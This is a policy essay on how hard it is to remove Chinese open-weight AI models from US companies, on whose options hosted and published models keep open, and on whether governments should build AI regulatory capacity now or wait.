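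Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, describes the report as warning that removal would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. But in the foreword, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the chairmen use "years" and "billions of dollars" to describe replacing earlier Chinese technology, such as network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. They write that replacing AI models "can take months of work". DoorDash estimated six months for one model built into a larger system, and the Pentagon needed seven months to remove Claude.

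A House committee warned about Huawei's equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to set up a $5 billion programme to replace it. Removing AI models doesn't require work on cell towers, but the models may be harder to find. People can adapt and rename a model and put it into other products without disclosing where it came from. If it takes six months to replace a known model, it could take years to remove all the unknown copies from the economy.

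A company can prepare cheaply by recording which models it uses and where. It can also keep its test questions and correct answers in a form that works with any model, since it will need them to check a replacement. According to the foreword, some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. These terms may not affect copies a company already has, but they could make staying with the same family of models expensive.

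### Whose options stay open

People often recommend an arrangement because it "keeps options open" without saying whose options. The operator of a hosted model can change course and leave customers with nothing. If the weights are published, customers can keep using the model for as long as they choose, but the publisher can no longer withdraw it. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use Claude for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic wanted to remain able to refuse two of those uses.

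People who might suffer from misuse usually have no contract with either the provider or the user. If criminals use a model to empty someone's bank account, the victim can't revoke their access and depends on an operator or government being able to act. This is the strongest reason not to let users completely bargain away the power to cut off access. But it justifies only the power to stop harmful use. It doesn't justify a provider ending a contract to weaken a competitor, because that doesn't protect anyone from misuse.

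### Preparing to regulate, or waiting

Governments face the Collingridge dilemma over AI laws, since they can regulate now, while they know little, or wait and risk acting too late. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) propose that governments avoid heavy rules for now and build the ability to regulate well later. Companies would have to report certain information about their most advanced models and accept audits. Governments would protect whistleblowers, hire experts and test models. They could also write some rules that take effect only if a stated danger appears.

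The argument for preparing now assumes that AI may transform society within ten years, that nobody knows how, that a technology with such military importance will need some government oversight, and that building a competent regulator takes years. The last assumption matters most when comparing preparation with waiting. Suppose preparation takes three years, there is a 10% chance that a serious danger will require regulation, and each year without competent rules would then cost $20 billion. Preparing now saves an expected $6 billion, so it is worth doing if it costs less than that.

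Winter and Bullock would spend an almost unlimited amount because they think the stakes are comparable to those of the Industrial Revolution. That makes sense only if the money improves the government's ability to act. But their individual proposals are modest. They calculate that an earlier reporting rule that the US government abandoned would have required about five companies to send an email every few months.

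In *The Value of Waiting*, Rinehart (2025) uses option value to argue against passing AI laws yet, because a regulator that waits can still act once it knows where the problems are. He adds that governments already have many tools, including consumer protection law, product recall powers and more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI.

The two sides agree that detailed rules written too early tend to fail. Winter and Bullock's example is a 2024 California bill that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it, and within months DeepSeek had released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. If the bill had become law, the legislature would have had to pass another to correct the threshold.

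Rinehart disagrees with Winter and Bullock about whether a government that does nothing still has the option to act. The June shutdown gives each side some support. As Rinehart would expect, officials found an existing law strong enough to take a model offline worldwide within hours. But they used it without a published test, the kind of poorly prepared intervention Winter and Bullock want to prevent. Waiting also gives companies time to become dependent, as small carriers did on Huawei, which makes acting later more expensive.

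The best objection to radical optionality is that a government may misuse the powers it builds up, which Bullock (2026) concedes he can't rule out. The risk differs between the proposals, because an official can cut people off by ordering a withdrawal but not by reading test results. A government could therefore start with reporting and testing, and add stronger powers only alongside the court review and published criteria that were missing in June.

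Rinehart concedes that his approach, which leaves the regulator free to decide later, creates uncertainty for the companies that use the technology, and that many of them would rather have clear rules. A law would remove some of that uncertainty without restricting any model in advance if it covered only when the government may withdraw a model, what the government must publish and how users can appeal.
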